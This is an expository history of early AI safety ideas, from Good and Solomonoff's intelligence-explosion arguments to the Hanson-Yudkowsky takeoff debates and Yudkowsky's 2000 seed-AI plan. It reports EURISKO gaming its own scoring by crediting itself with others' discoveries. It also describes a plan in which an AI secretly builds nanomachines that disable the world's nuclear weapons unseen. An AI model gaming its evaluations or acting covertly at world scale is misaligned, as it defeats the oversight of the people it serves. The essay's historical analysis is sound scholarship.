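# Early AI Safety Research and the Assumption of an Intelligence Explosion

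## The intelligence explosion and the first organisations that took it seriously

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The oldest organisation in the field, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, dates from 2000, when no computer program came near human ability outside narrow tasks such as chess. Its founders had little interest in the programs of their day, but expected that someone would eventually write one that could improve itself and might soon afterwards be more capable than all of humanity. That expectation is decades older than the field and shaped what the first researchers chose to work on.

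An *intelligence explosion* is a chain of improvements in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again, until human intelligence is far behind. For example, a program might design computer chips better than any engineer can, and its successors might run on those chips and design even better ones. The process that would drive this chain is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI's improvements to AI make it better at finding the next improvements. A program that speeds up its own search for shortcuts, and then uses the faster search to find more of them, is improving itself recursively. A program that only gets better at chess with practice doesn't qualify, because it isn't getting better at improving itself.

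A *seed AI* is a program that starts out less capable than a human and is designed to understand and rewrite itself until it exceeds human ability. For example, it might be unable to hold a conversation but able to read its own source code, and use that skill to build all the others. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts minutes to months, and a soft takeoff lasts years or decades. If an AI matched a good engineer in March and outclassed every engineering firm in the world by April, the takeoff would be hard.

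### The idea before the organisations

Five writers did most to form the idea of an intelligence explosion between the 1940s and the 1990s, and they differed considerably on how fast it would happen. I. J. Good and Ray Solomonoff gave reasons for the pace they expected, Vernor Vinge offered an analogy, and Marvin Minsky asserted a pace without supporting it. John von Neumann, with whom accounts of the idea usually start, made no claim about pace.

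Von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the designers of the modern computer, came to the subject through a puzzle about reproduction, which he set out in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and instructions for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things descend from ancestors far simpler than themselves. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) proposed that automata below a critical size can build only automata simpler than themselves, while a properly arranged automaton above that size can build more complex ones, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that an automaton made from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts would need millions of parts to reach the critical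 size, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He was describing what is possible in principle, and did not discuss in this passage how long a generation takes. By complexity he meant the difficulty of what an automaton can do, which is broader than intelligence.

Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958 that was published the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would occur and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He expected the change to be quick because no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near a critical size, so people would go in a very short time from having no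 very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore considered work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

The premise that AI would become useful only late in its development has not held up well. Machine translation, image recognition and chatbots all had millions of users long before any machine could take over science. But late usefulness would be a real reason to expect rapid change, and that reason does not depend on self-improvement.

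Three years later, Good (1962) added a second reason in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. If outstanding minds cost little more to build than ordinary ones, machines will not stay at the human level for long. Good also defined his central term, "explosive", as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, with medicine, for instance, making major advances every month. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. An editor of the volume inserted a dissenting note suggesting that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would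 make slow progress on them.

The passage that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
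4. Those machines could design better ones in their turn, and so on. (Good leaves this step unstated.)
5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that the machine would design better machines than people do. It might still be unable to design anything better than itself, or it might manage a few improvements, each harder to find than the last, until it could find no more. Good's conclusion depends on the fourth step, which he did not argue for. The argument sets no timescale, so it is as consistent with a century of steady, machine-led progress as with a week of it. It also starts from a machine already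 far beyond human ability. To get there from a human-level machine, Good relied on the remark that doubling the cost would probably be enough, which repeats the baby Newton point and which he did not support with a calculation.

Good's dates were also wrong. In 1959 he predicted a useful artificial brain in about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. These errors are reason to doubt his forecasts of when such a machine would arrive, but they don't settle what would happen after it did.

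Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, applied von Neumann's idea of a critical size to software. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 1966 that a program with a model of its own workings could use its problem-solving power to improve itself, but that the programs of the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He predicted that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", but he did not explain why it would be rapid.

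The first attempt to calculate the pace came from Solomonoff, who had founded the mathematical theory of inductive inference on which much later work on ideal AI draws. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, laid out a series of milestones. They include a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, a machine with roughly human ability in certain fields, a machine equal to the whole computer science community, and one many times beyond it. For the last stretch he wrote down two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, counted so that it equals 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

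dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In words, the community grows by the money spent times what the money buys, and computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers are working on it. Solomonoff set the constant *A* at about 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double the power per dollar every four years, as it was then doing. Together the two equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

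The square matters because a quantity that grows in proportion to the square of its size reaches infinity at a definite date, whereas growth in proportion to size is exponential and never becomes infinite. With *R* = 1, which is enough spending to add a second community in one year at the starting prices, that date is less than five years away. With a tenth of that spending it is about eleven years away, and with a hundredth about twenty-one.

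Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down somewhere before that point, and expected at least a hundredfold growth over the eleven years. He said the assumption most likely to fail was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. The decline had depended on a series of radically new technologies, and there was only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. He also assumed in the second equation, without comment, that twice as many researchers always make twice as much progress, no matter how many of the easy discoveries have already been made.

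Solomonoff allowed about ten years to get from one human-level machine to ten thousand of them, and about eleven more to reach the hundredfold community. Going from human level to far beyond it in about two decades is a soft takeoff, slower than the word "explosion" suggests. Solomonoff was the only early writer who derived a pace from stated assumptions, and his figure was the slowest.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea famous at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He called the event the *singularity*, a point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Von Neumann had used the same word in conversation, apparently for technological progress in general, but Vinge tied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005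 or after 2030, an estimate based largely on trends in computer hardware.

Vinge based his case for speed on evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such mental trials at much higher speeds would bring a break as large as the one between animals and people. Vinge wrote that he had only analogies for what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the event. The analogy with evolution makes a large increase in speed plausible, but it doesn't show whether a takeoff would last a day or twenty years.

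He was less committed than many of his readers to the idea that superhuman intelligence would come from a self-improving program. He thought it might also come from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain, and that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI. He also described how the expectation might fail. If nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware progress would level off early in the new century and the runaway would never start.

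### Four claims in one phrase

By the end of the 1990s, the term "intelligence explosion" had come to refer to several beliefs at once, four of which are relevant to what the first safety researchers did.

1. There is a threshold: a level of ability past which a machine's improvements to itself keep leading to further improvements.
2. Crossing it is fast, taking months or less.
3. It happens inside one project, which leaves the rest of the world behind.
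4. The goals that the first system starts with decide the result.

The early writers accepted some of these claims and rejected others. Solomonoff described growth without a sharp threshold, spread over thousands of machines. Good expected many excellent machines soon after the first. He thought a single machine would come about only by arrangement, and in 1962 he proposed that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, with the United Nations in control. Good came closest to the later view on the fourth claim, writing in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Solomonoff worried more about people, who had made poor use of nuclear energy even with decades to think about it and would now have to absorb a century of inventions in a year.

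Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, tied the claims together. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote his early "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI to pass human level has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky presented this power as a direct consequence of how fast such a system could improve itself, so the third claim depended on the second. The fourth depended on the third, because one system's goals determine the outcome only if no other system or group of people can resist it. If the crossing takes twenty years, competitors have time to catch up, and the last two claims need a different argument.

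### A short chronology

The people who took these claims seriously enough to organise around them were few, and many of them knew each other.

- **1986.** Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare for nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. AI was a neighbouring concern: Vinge cites Drexler as expecting superhuman machines in the near future and proposing to confine them with rules or physical barriers.
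- **1991.** The Extropians mailing list started, an email forum on life extension, nanotechnology, AI and related subjects. Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all took part during the 1990s.
- **2000.** Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax filings gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By MIRI's own account, the first goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and the turn to safety came between 2000 and 2003.
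- **2005.** Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, with threats to humanity's survival, AI among them, as its main subject.
- **2013.** The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012, probably because the institute sold the "Singularity" name and its annual conference that December, a month before it announced the new name.

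## Why self-improvement was expected to take off at a threshold

The idea that self-improvement takes off past a threshold got its first detailed defence and criticism on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998. Hanson had collected comments on Vinge's singularity from about a dozen people, and subscribers spent two weeks arguing over them. Hanson's own contribution, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), reduced the disagreement to a question of pace. He believed most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might transform the world at some point in the next billion years, but Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

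Hanson took Vinge's argument about faster mental trials to mean that faster processors speed up progress. He pointed out that progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains kept running at the same speed, and that computers became enormously faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

The philosopher Max More was sure that AI would reach the human level some day, but he doubted that it would go straight on to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky made the threshold argument in reply to him.

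### Snaps and bottlenecks

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, used three quantities to describe a seed AI. *Power* is the computing hardware it runs on. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence its program gets from a given amount of power. *Intelligence* is the result of the two. A more intelligent program can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again, on the same hardware.

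Yudkowsky called the threshold the Transcend Point. In the definition that Hanson (1998) quoted in his reply, it is the point where each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain that is as large or larger, or at least large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck below this point until it understood its own architecture, meaning how the parts of its program fit together. After that, he expected it to "go all the way".

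Yudkowsky was less sure about the effect of hardware. If the first seed AI was so inefficient that it needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, it would have a huge reserve to draw on once it learned to use that power well. If its programmers made it efficient from the start, it might match a human with a tenth of a brain's power and have little left to gain from optimisation. Such an AI could stay at the human level, the level More had asked about, for years until hardware improved. The first detailed version of the argument therefore allowed for a pause, which Yudkowsky put at ten years at most.

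Hanson asked for a stronger argument, and Yudkowsky replied on 8 September that a seed AI would improve in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement coming only from human help or added power. He reasoned that each increase in intelligence either yields enough efficiency to sustain further self-improvement or doesn't. He granted that the AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap happen.

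Any process either sustains its own growth or does not, and one that does can still grow slowly, as a savings account does at two per cent a year. To conclude that the change would be sudden, Yudkowsky also had to claim that the middle ground is narrow, so that improvement is nearly always either very easy or very hard. His evidence was that all the AI programs of the time behaved this way.

Hanson thought the obvious place to look was the one long case of growing intelligence on record. People know and can do vastly more than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, and he drew three lessons from how that happened:

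- People take the easy, valuable improvements first. Being smarter makes any given improvement easier, but the ones that remain are harder, and the two effects work against each other.
- Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature improves itself alone.
- Big, easy wins are very rare. Most growth comes from the accumulation of many small improvements.

If the easy improvements run out, self-improvement can fade after it has started. If growth is social, a lone program in a laboratory lacks most of what made human growth possible. Hanson developed this point at length ten years later. If big improvements are rare, a program might keep improving without any sudden jumps.

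Yudkowsky replied that human history is a different kind of process. Evolution improved the brain, and the brain improved tools and institutions, but the brain never redesigned itself the way a seed AI would. He also read the record differently, arguing that evolution had long periods of stability and then sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and that the history of AI was "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures".

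In his next post, on 10 September, Hanson proposed a test of that last claim. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of AI, he argued, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. Yudkowsky promptly wrote down five, in about a sentence each, and added that the central idea of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. But he granted that the body of science around such an idea consists largely of small insights, which is close to what Hanson had been saying.

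Hanson also pointed out that past breakthroughs had changed how fast things grew without causing a sudden jump in their level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He also offered Yudkowsky the example of cultures, which change themselves all the time by choosing what to teach the young.

By then the two agreed on little about what would count as evidence. Yudkowsky said he was projecting from a model of a seed AI, but he had only a design for one, so there was nothing to test. On 17 September he rejected every historical comparison that Hanson had offered and wrote that the valid reasons were "accessible only through technical knowledge". Hanson's comparisons could at least be checked, though none of them involved a mind that could edit its own workings. In his post of 10 September, Yudkowsky had listed his projections in order and drawn a line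 to mark where the guesses began, and the snap that would carry an AI far above the human level was below that line.

### Vinge's odds

Vinge himself kept his options open. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, he sorted the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all. He thought betting on them was foolish, but gave this order, from most to least probable:

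1. A very hard takeoff in fine-grained distributed systems, which are networks of many small processors.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which computers make people smarter.
4. "Metaman", in which human society and its machines gradually come to work as one organism. Vinge rated this as likely as amplification and expected it to bring a very gentle takeoff.

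His two likeliest outcomes are opposites, which fits the idea that the middle ground is narrow.

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge gave the failure case a half-joking formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the best possible performance of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software performance, so a machine that designs faster hardware would get diminishing returns. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true. He still expected a very fast transition, although he hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer.

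### The multiplication factor

By 2008 Yudkowsky had found a cleaner way to state the threshold, using a number from nuclear physics. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of further improvements, of equal size, that one improvement makes possible. One improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. After *n* rounds the total is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

When *k* is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of 10, including the original, and the process stops. When *k* is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. With *k* = 1.1, the hundredth round alone is about 14,000 times the size of the original improvement.

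| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 1.1 | 19 | about 150,000 |

The threshold is real, but its effects appear gradually. After ten rounds, the process with *k* = 1.1 has produced less than three times as much as the one with *k* = 0.9.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave an example in *Recursion, Magic* of a loop that falls well short of the threshold. An optimising compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose one compiles itself, becomes 20% faster, and uses the time it saves to look for more optimisations. This is recursive self-improvement with *k* = 0.2, so the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, but never exceeds 25%.

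*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky 2008) illustrates what happens past the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits per split. The team stacked uranium and graphite in layers, and Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, he had the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons, drawn out in steps. After each step, the radiation rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep rising. It did, doubling every two minutes, with *k* at 1.0006.

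With a neutron multiplication factor of 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again. Anyone who had seen the effect of the earlier layers but didn't know Fermi's theory would have expected the next layer to have a similar effect. The example is a good answer to people who think self-improvement must stay limited because it always has been.

Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was inexact. A pile of uranium repeats the same event, but a program can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. Discoveries also differ so much that they are hard to measure in a common unit, and without a unit *k* has no definite value.

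One commenter on the essay objected that Fermi could predict from theory which layer would matter, while Yudkowsky had only a general warning that surprises happen. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), concedes that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi modelled his reactor, and treats this as grounds for alarm. Not knowing where a threshold lies is a reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that the threshold is close.

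### From the threshold to a fast takeoff

Reaching *k* = 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, partly because *k* can change along the way. Suppose it starts at 1.1 and falls by 1% with every round because the easy improvements are made first. By the eleventh round it is below 1. The largest round is only about 1.65 times the size of the original improvement, and the process yields about 35 improvements before it fades out.

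On the other hand, *k* could rise, because each improvement makes the program better at finding others. In his point about easy wins, Hanson argued that these two effects had offset each other in human history. Whether they would also do so in an AI is an empirical question, which economists and forecasters took up much later.

How *k* reaches 1 also matters. When *k* is 0.5, each improvement people make is worth 2; at 0.9 it is worth 10, and at 0.99 it is worth 100. If *k* climbed slowly, as Paul Christiano's later case for gradual progress would suggest, AI research would speed up dramatically before the threshold, and people would have some warning.

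Good's argument left open whether a machine could design anything better than itself. J. S. Hall adds that even an AI able to build another as capable as itself would not necessarily be able to improve without limit.

The next difficulty is that *k* describes growth per round, so the speed of a takeoff also depends on how long each round takes. With *k* = 1.1, the size of each improvement doubles about every seven rounds. If a round takes a day, it doubles about every week, and the takeoff is hard. If a round takes a year, perhaps because each improvement needs a new generation of chips, doubling takes about seven years, and the takeoff is soft.

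With *k* = 1.0006, the number of neutrons in Fermi's reactor took about 1,150 rounds to double. It doubled every two minutes, so a round lasted about a tenth of a second on average, which is slow for a nuclear reaction. Most neutrons come out at once, but a few appear after a delay, and a pile barely above *k* = 1 needs these late neutrons to sustain the reaction. At about 0.65% above 1, the immediate neutrons are enough on their own, and the pile explodes. Fermi could run his reactor for twenty-eight minutes, while the radiation rose about 16,000-fold, largely because the rounds were long.

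Finally, self-improvement depends on more than a program's own code. Yudkowsky said in 1998 that the amount of hardware could impose a bottleneck almost anywhere. An AI that needs to test its ideas also has to wait for the results of experiments, however quickly it thinks. Human help makes it harder to tell whether a program has passed the threshold. If *k* is 0.9 and people contribute one improvement every round, the combined rate settles at ten improvements a round. The program would look like an impressive self-improver, but its progress would gradually stop if people stopped contributing.

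Yudkowsky himself used this point to explain why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and planned to use better tools to build still better tools, never advanced faster than the rest of the world. The mouse helped with some of the work of improving computers, but people still had to do the rest. In 1998, Yudkowsky had treated slow improvement with human help as the exception to his rule, but it is the normal condition of an AI project, at least at the start.

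### EURISKO

By then, one program could already partly improve itself. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976 to fix a fault in his earlier program AM, which made discoveries in elementary mathematics. AM modified and combined concepts using *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any concept that had few examples. It rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers, but its results began to worsen after about 200 discoveries. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

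Lenat decided that AM's heuristics suited sets, where it had started, and that it needed new ones for numbers. So he built EURISKO, which could examine, alter and combine heuristics as it did other concepts. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example. The program found that one heuristic had been useful many times, and generalised it by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never really relevant in the extra cases. EURISKO deleted it and added a rule against making that kind of change.

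EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The program simulated thousands of battles, compared the winning fleets with the losing ones, and turned the differences into design rules. Most players brought about twenty large ships with light armour and one huge gun each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. EURISKO won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

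Lenat helped EURISKO win by going through its results every morning, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the victory and the program with 40%.

It was less successful at improving itself. Lenat gave it fifty heuristics for mathematics, and after about 500 hours it had found eleven valuable new ones, but none that he considered powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Whenever it modified its own control code, it introduced a bug. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable ideas. To stop this sort of cheating, Lenat had to prevent the program from modifying a small part of its code.

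In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, EURISKO "ran out of steam" because its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and Lenat could not push it any further. In other words, *k* was below 1. Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, say that EURISKO was also limited because someone had to supply many new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject it worked on. Haase remarked in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that even in mathematics, no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

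Yudkowsky and Hanson had both cited EURISKO in support of their views in 1998. Yudkowsky considered it one of AI's few big wins, the discovery that heuristics that apply to any subject can also apply to heuristics. Hanson replied that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from it. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. He was doing this in his next project, Cyc, a large database of common sense. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed to reach any of its major goals.

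Supporters and critics of the threshold idea could both cite EURISKO because its failure has several possible explanations. Yudkowsky thought the program lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. If so, a program with insight might keep improving past the point where EURISKO stopped. If Lenat was right that it lacked knowledge, no single advance would be enough to get past that point.

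Lenat gave another explanation in his 1983 paper, that small changes to a rule produce useful new rules only when the language expresses rules briefly. After he redesigned the language so that the typical piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, EURISKO began to find good heuristics much more often. EURISKO is only one program, and its author pruned it every day, so it can't settle which explanation is correct. But it is good evidence that giving a program access to its own rules is not enough to start an explosion.

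### A keyhole for moderate speed

In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that when a process feeds its output back into itself, it should either peter out quickly or run away. A smooth, moderate takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. The essay appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which covers their longer dispute over whether one AI could outpace the rest of the world.

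The returns would also have to stay balanced through several sudden changes. An AI that was improving slowly might take over thousands of poorly defended computers, or rent them, and gain more hardware in minutes than the human brain had gained in millions of years of evolution. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile that is not yet critical. Another jump would come when the AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

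The case for sudden changes is stronger than the case that a moderate takeoff would require a finely tuned growth rate. Compound interest is the simplest process in which output adds to further growth, and it can run at any rate. Growth of 3% a year and growth of 3% an hour follow the same equation, and neither needs fine tuning. One commenter on the essay objected that because the growth rate can take any value, a moderate takeoff doesn't depend on a special one, and there is no clear line between slow and fast.

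Yudkowsky also wrote that jumps, bottlenecks and lucky finds made it impossible to calculate the course of a takeoff, so he would stick to qualitative predictions. A reader named Phil replied that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is different from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought the speeds people would call moderate were a small part of the possible range, so an AI was unlikely to land among them by chance.

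The chance of a soft takeoff depends on how one spreads probability across the possible durations. Suppose a takeoff could last anywhere from one second to a thousand years, with every tenfold range equally likely. Then there is about a 16% chance that it lasts between one and fifty years, and a little over a 50% chance that it lasts between a minute and a year. A fast takeoff is more likely under this assumption, but a soft one is not very unlikely.

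Spreading the chances so evenly is also unjustified. As Phil pointed out, people would do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and the AI would depend on the human economy for its parts even after that. Its first rounds of improvement would therefore take about as long as human research does. Concluding that it would exceed that pace within days requires knowing how quickly the rounds get shorter and how *k* changes as they do.

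## The plan to build a self-improving AI first, 1998–2003

Yudkowsky began designing a seed AI before the 1998 argument about its speed was over. To answer Max More, he had tried to write down the properties that would determine whether such a program stopped at the human level. He realised that they belonged on a page of their own, which became *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Over the next four years he wrote a plan for reaching the Singularity and two longer versions of the theory.

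The project looked feasible to people who believed that a program could take over its own development once it passed some threshold. They would only have to write the program up to that point, and a small group could hope to end up with something far more capable than anything its members could write by hand.

### Intelligence as a set of modules

Yudkowsky (1998) described *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* as a 210-kilobyte text that was about half finished. The basic unit of the proposed AI was the *domdule*, or domain module, which gives an AI four abilities in one subject. For example, a chess domdule would represent the board, notice that a knight attacks the queen, understand which goals a move would serve, and invent a move that serves them.

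Some readers objected that telling a program to increase its intelligence would be circular if intelligence meant the ability to increase intelligence. *Coding a Transhuman AI* replied that the human brain has more than a hundred distinct areas, each doing a job quite unlike intelligence as a whole, and that an AI could therefore make measurable improvements to its own modules one at a time, without facing the vague task of making itself smarter. Dan Fabulich, a subscriber to the Extropians list, later quoted this reply.

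That deals with the circle, but measurable improvements to separate parts can run out, as they do for a compiler that compiles itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) conceded that an AI able to rewrite all its own code might end up highly optimised but still unable to do scientific research. To go further, it would need a "fundamental spark of creativity", which he left to the last stage of the plan.

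### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky published the *Plan* on 1 January 2000. Its goal was to create, by 2010 and preferably by 2005, at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. He presented these years as deadlines and said they were not the most likely dates.

The catastrophe Yudkowsky had in mind was a war fought with nanotechnology. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that weapons made by molecular machines would lack those limitations. He expected powerful organisations to develop such weapons as fast as they could and use them at once for blackmail or attack. He thought most of humanity would probably die and that everyone might, although he admitted finding it hard to picture the steps in between.

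He derived the deadline from what he called "Current Rate No Singularity" dates. Each is his guess at when a technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort to speed it up and none of the others arrived first:

| Technology | Date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
| AI | 2020 |
| Uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer | 2040 |

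AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky thought that money and programmers could close the gap. Uploading was too far behind to catch up.

The target of 2010 therefore came from a forecast about nanotechnology, but the plan also needed a fast takeoff. An AI that reached the human level in 2009 and then took twenty years to get much further would be no help against a war in 2010. Yudkowsky expected intelligence to rise sharply around the human level, because modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. The comparison is hypothetical, since Neanderthals had no computers. It makes it plausible that a modest difference between brains can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how long an AI would take to improve by that much.

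In the *Plan*'s final stage, the institute would run its AI on its own machines or quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars. The AI would then use a small laboratory to develop full nanotechnology, probably within a couple of days. Its microscopic machines would spread around the world and disable nuclear weapons before anyone knew the machines existed. If the AI was only as intelligent as a person, Yudkowsky wrote, the institute would have to announce it and hope for the best.

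He also made plans for losing the race. One was to design space stations where part of humanity could survive. Another was to prepare a seed AI that would make up for its lack of intelligence with the huge computing power that nanotechnology would provide.

### A language, an industry and a mind

In January 2000 Yudkowsky still believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He proposed to spread the work over thousands of programmers, most of whom would have ordinary reasons to take part:

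1. *Flare* would be a new programming language. Programs, their data and the record of what they were doing would all be in XML, a text format in which it is easy to attach notes to anything. An AI could then annotate a program as it came to understand it.
2. *Aicore* would be a framework for AI programs, with domdules that anyone could extend. Like the operating system Linux, it would be open-source, meaning that volunteers could read and improve its code.
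3. An AI industry would grow up around Aicore. Its first products would help people write and debug software.
4. A self-optimising compiler would translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code, so that the AI could understand and improve every part of itself.
5. *Elisson*, the seed AI, would combine the best of this work and carry on alone.

The plan was for the industry to pay for most of this. Yudkowsky noted that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest cut in the cost of writing software would be worth a great deal. He called this "mundane AI" and preferred it to replacing human experts, which AI companies had often promised and failed to do. Businesses would improve Aicore for profit, and each improvement would also bring the seed AI closer.

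Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would get the work started and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. One developer would work on Flare while he worked on Aicore. He allowed four years to win a substantial number of users and six more for everything else. He had over 500 kilobytes of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for describing a product that did not exist.

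Yudkowsky tried to design the plan so that its early stages would do some good even if the later ones failed. Better programming tools, for example, are useful whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. Only the last stage, in which one program does in days what the whole industry could not, requires the explosion.

### A sense for code

Yudkowsky had another reason to start with software. People take in a picture at a glance because the brain's visual cortex turns patches of light into edges, surfaces and objects before conscious thought begins. No part of the brain does this for computer code, so programmers have to read it line by line and work out what it does. He compared them to blind painters who fill in a picture pixel by pixel. An AI could have the missing part, which he called a *codic cortex*. He modeled it on the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who had described vision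 as a series of steps from patches of light to objects.

The idea of a sense for code is important to the threshold argument. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, suggested that a mind with such a sense might program better than people do while its general intelligence was still "relatively primitive". Self-improvement could then take off well before the AI matched people at anything else.

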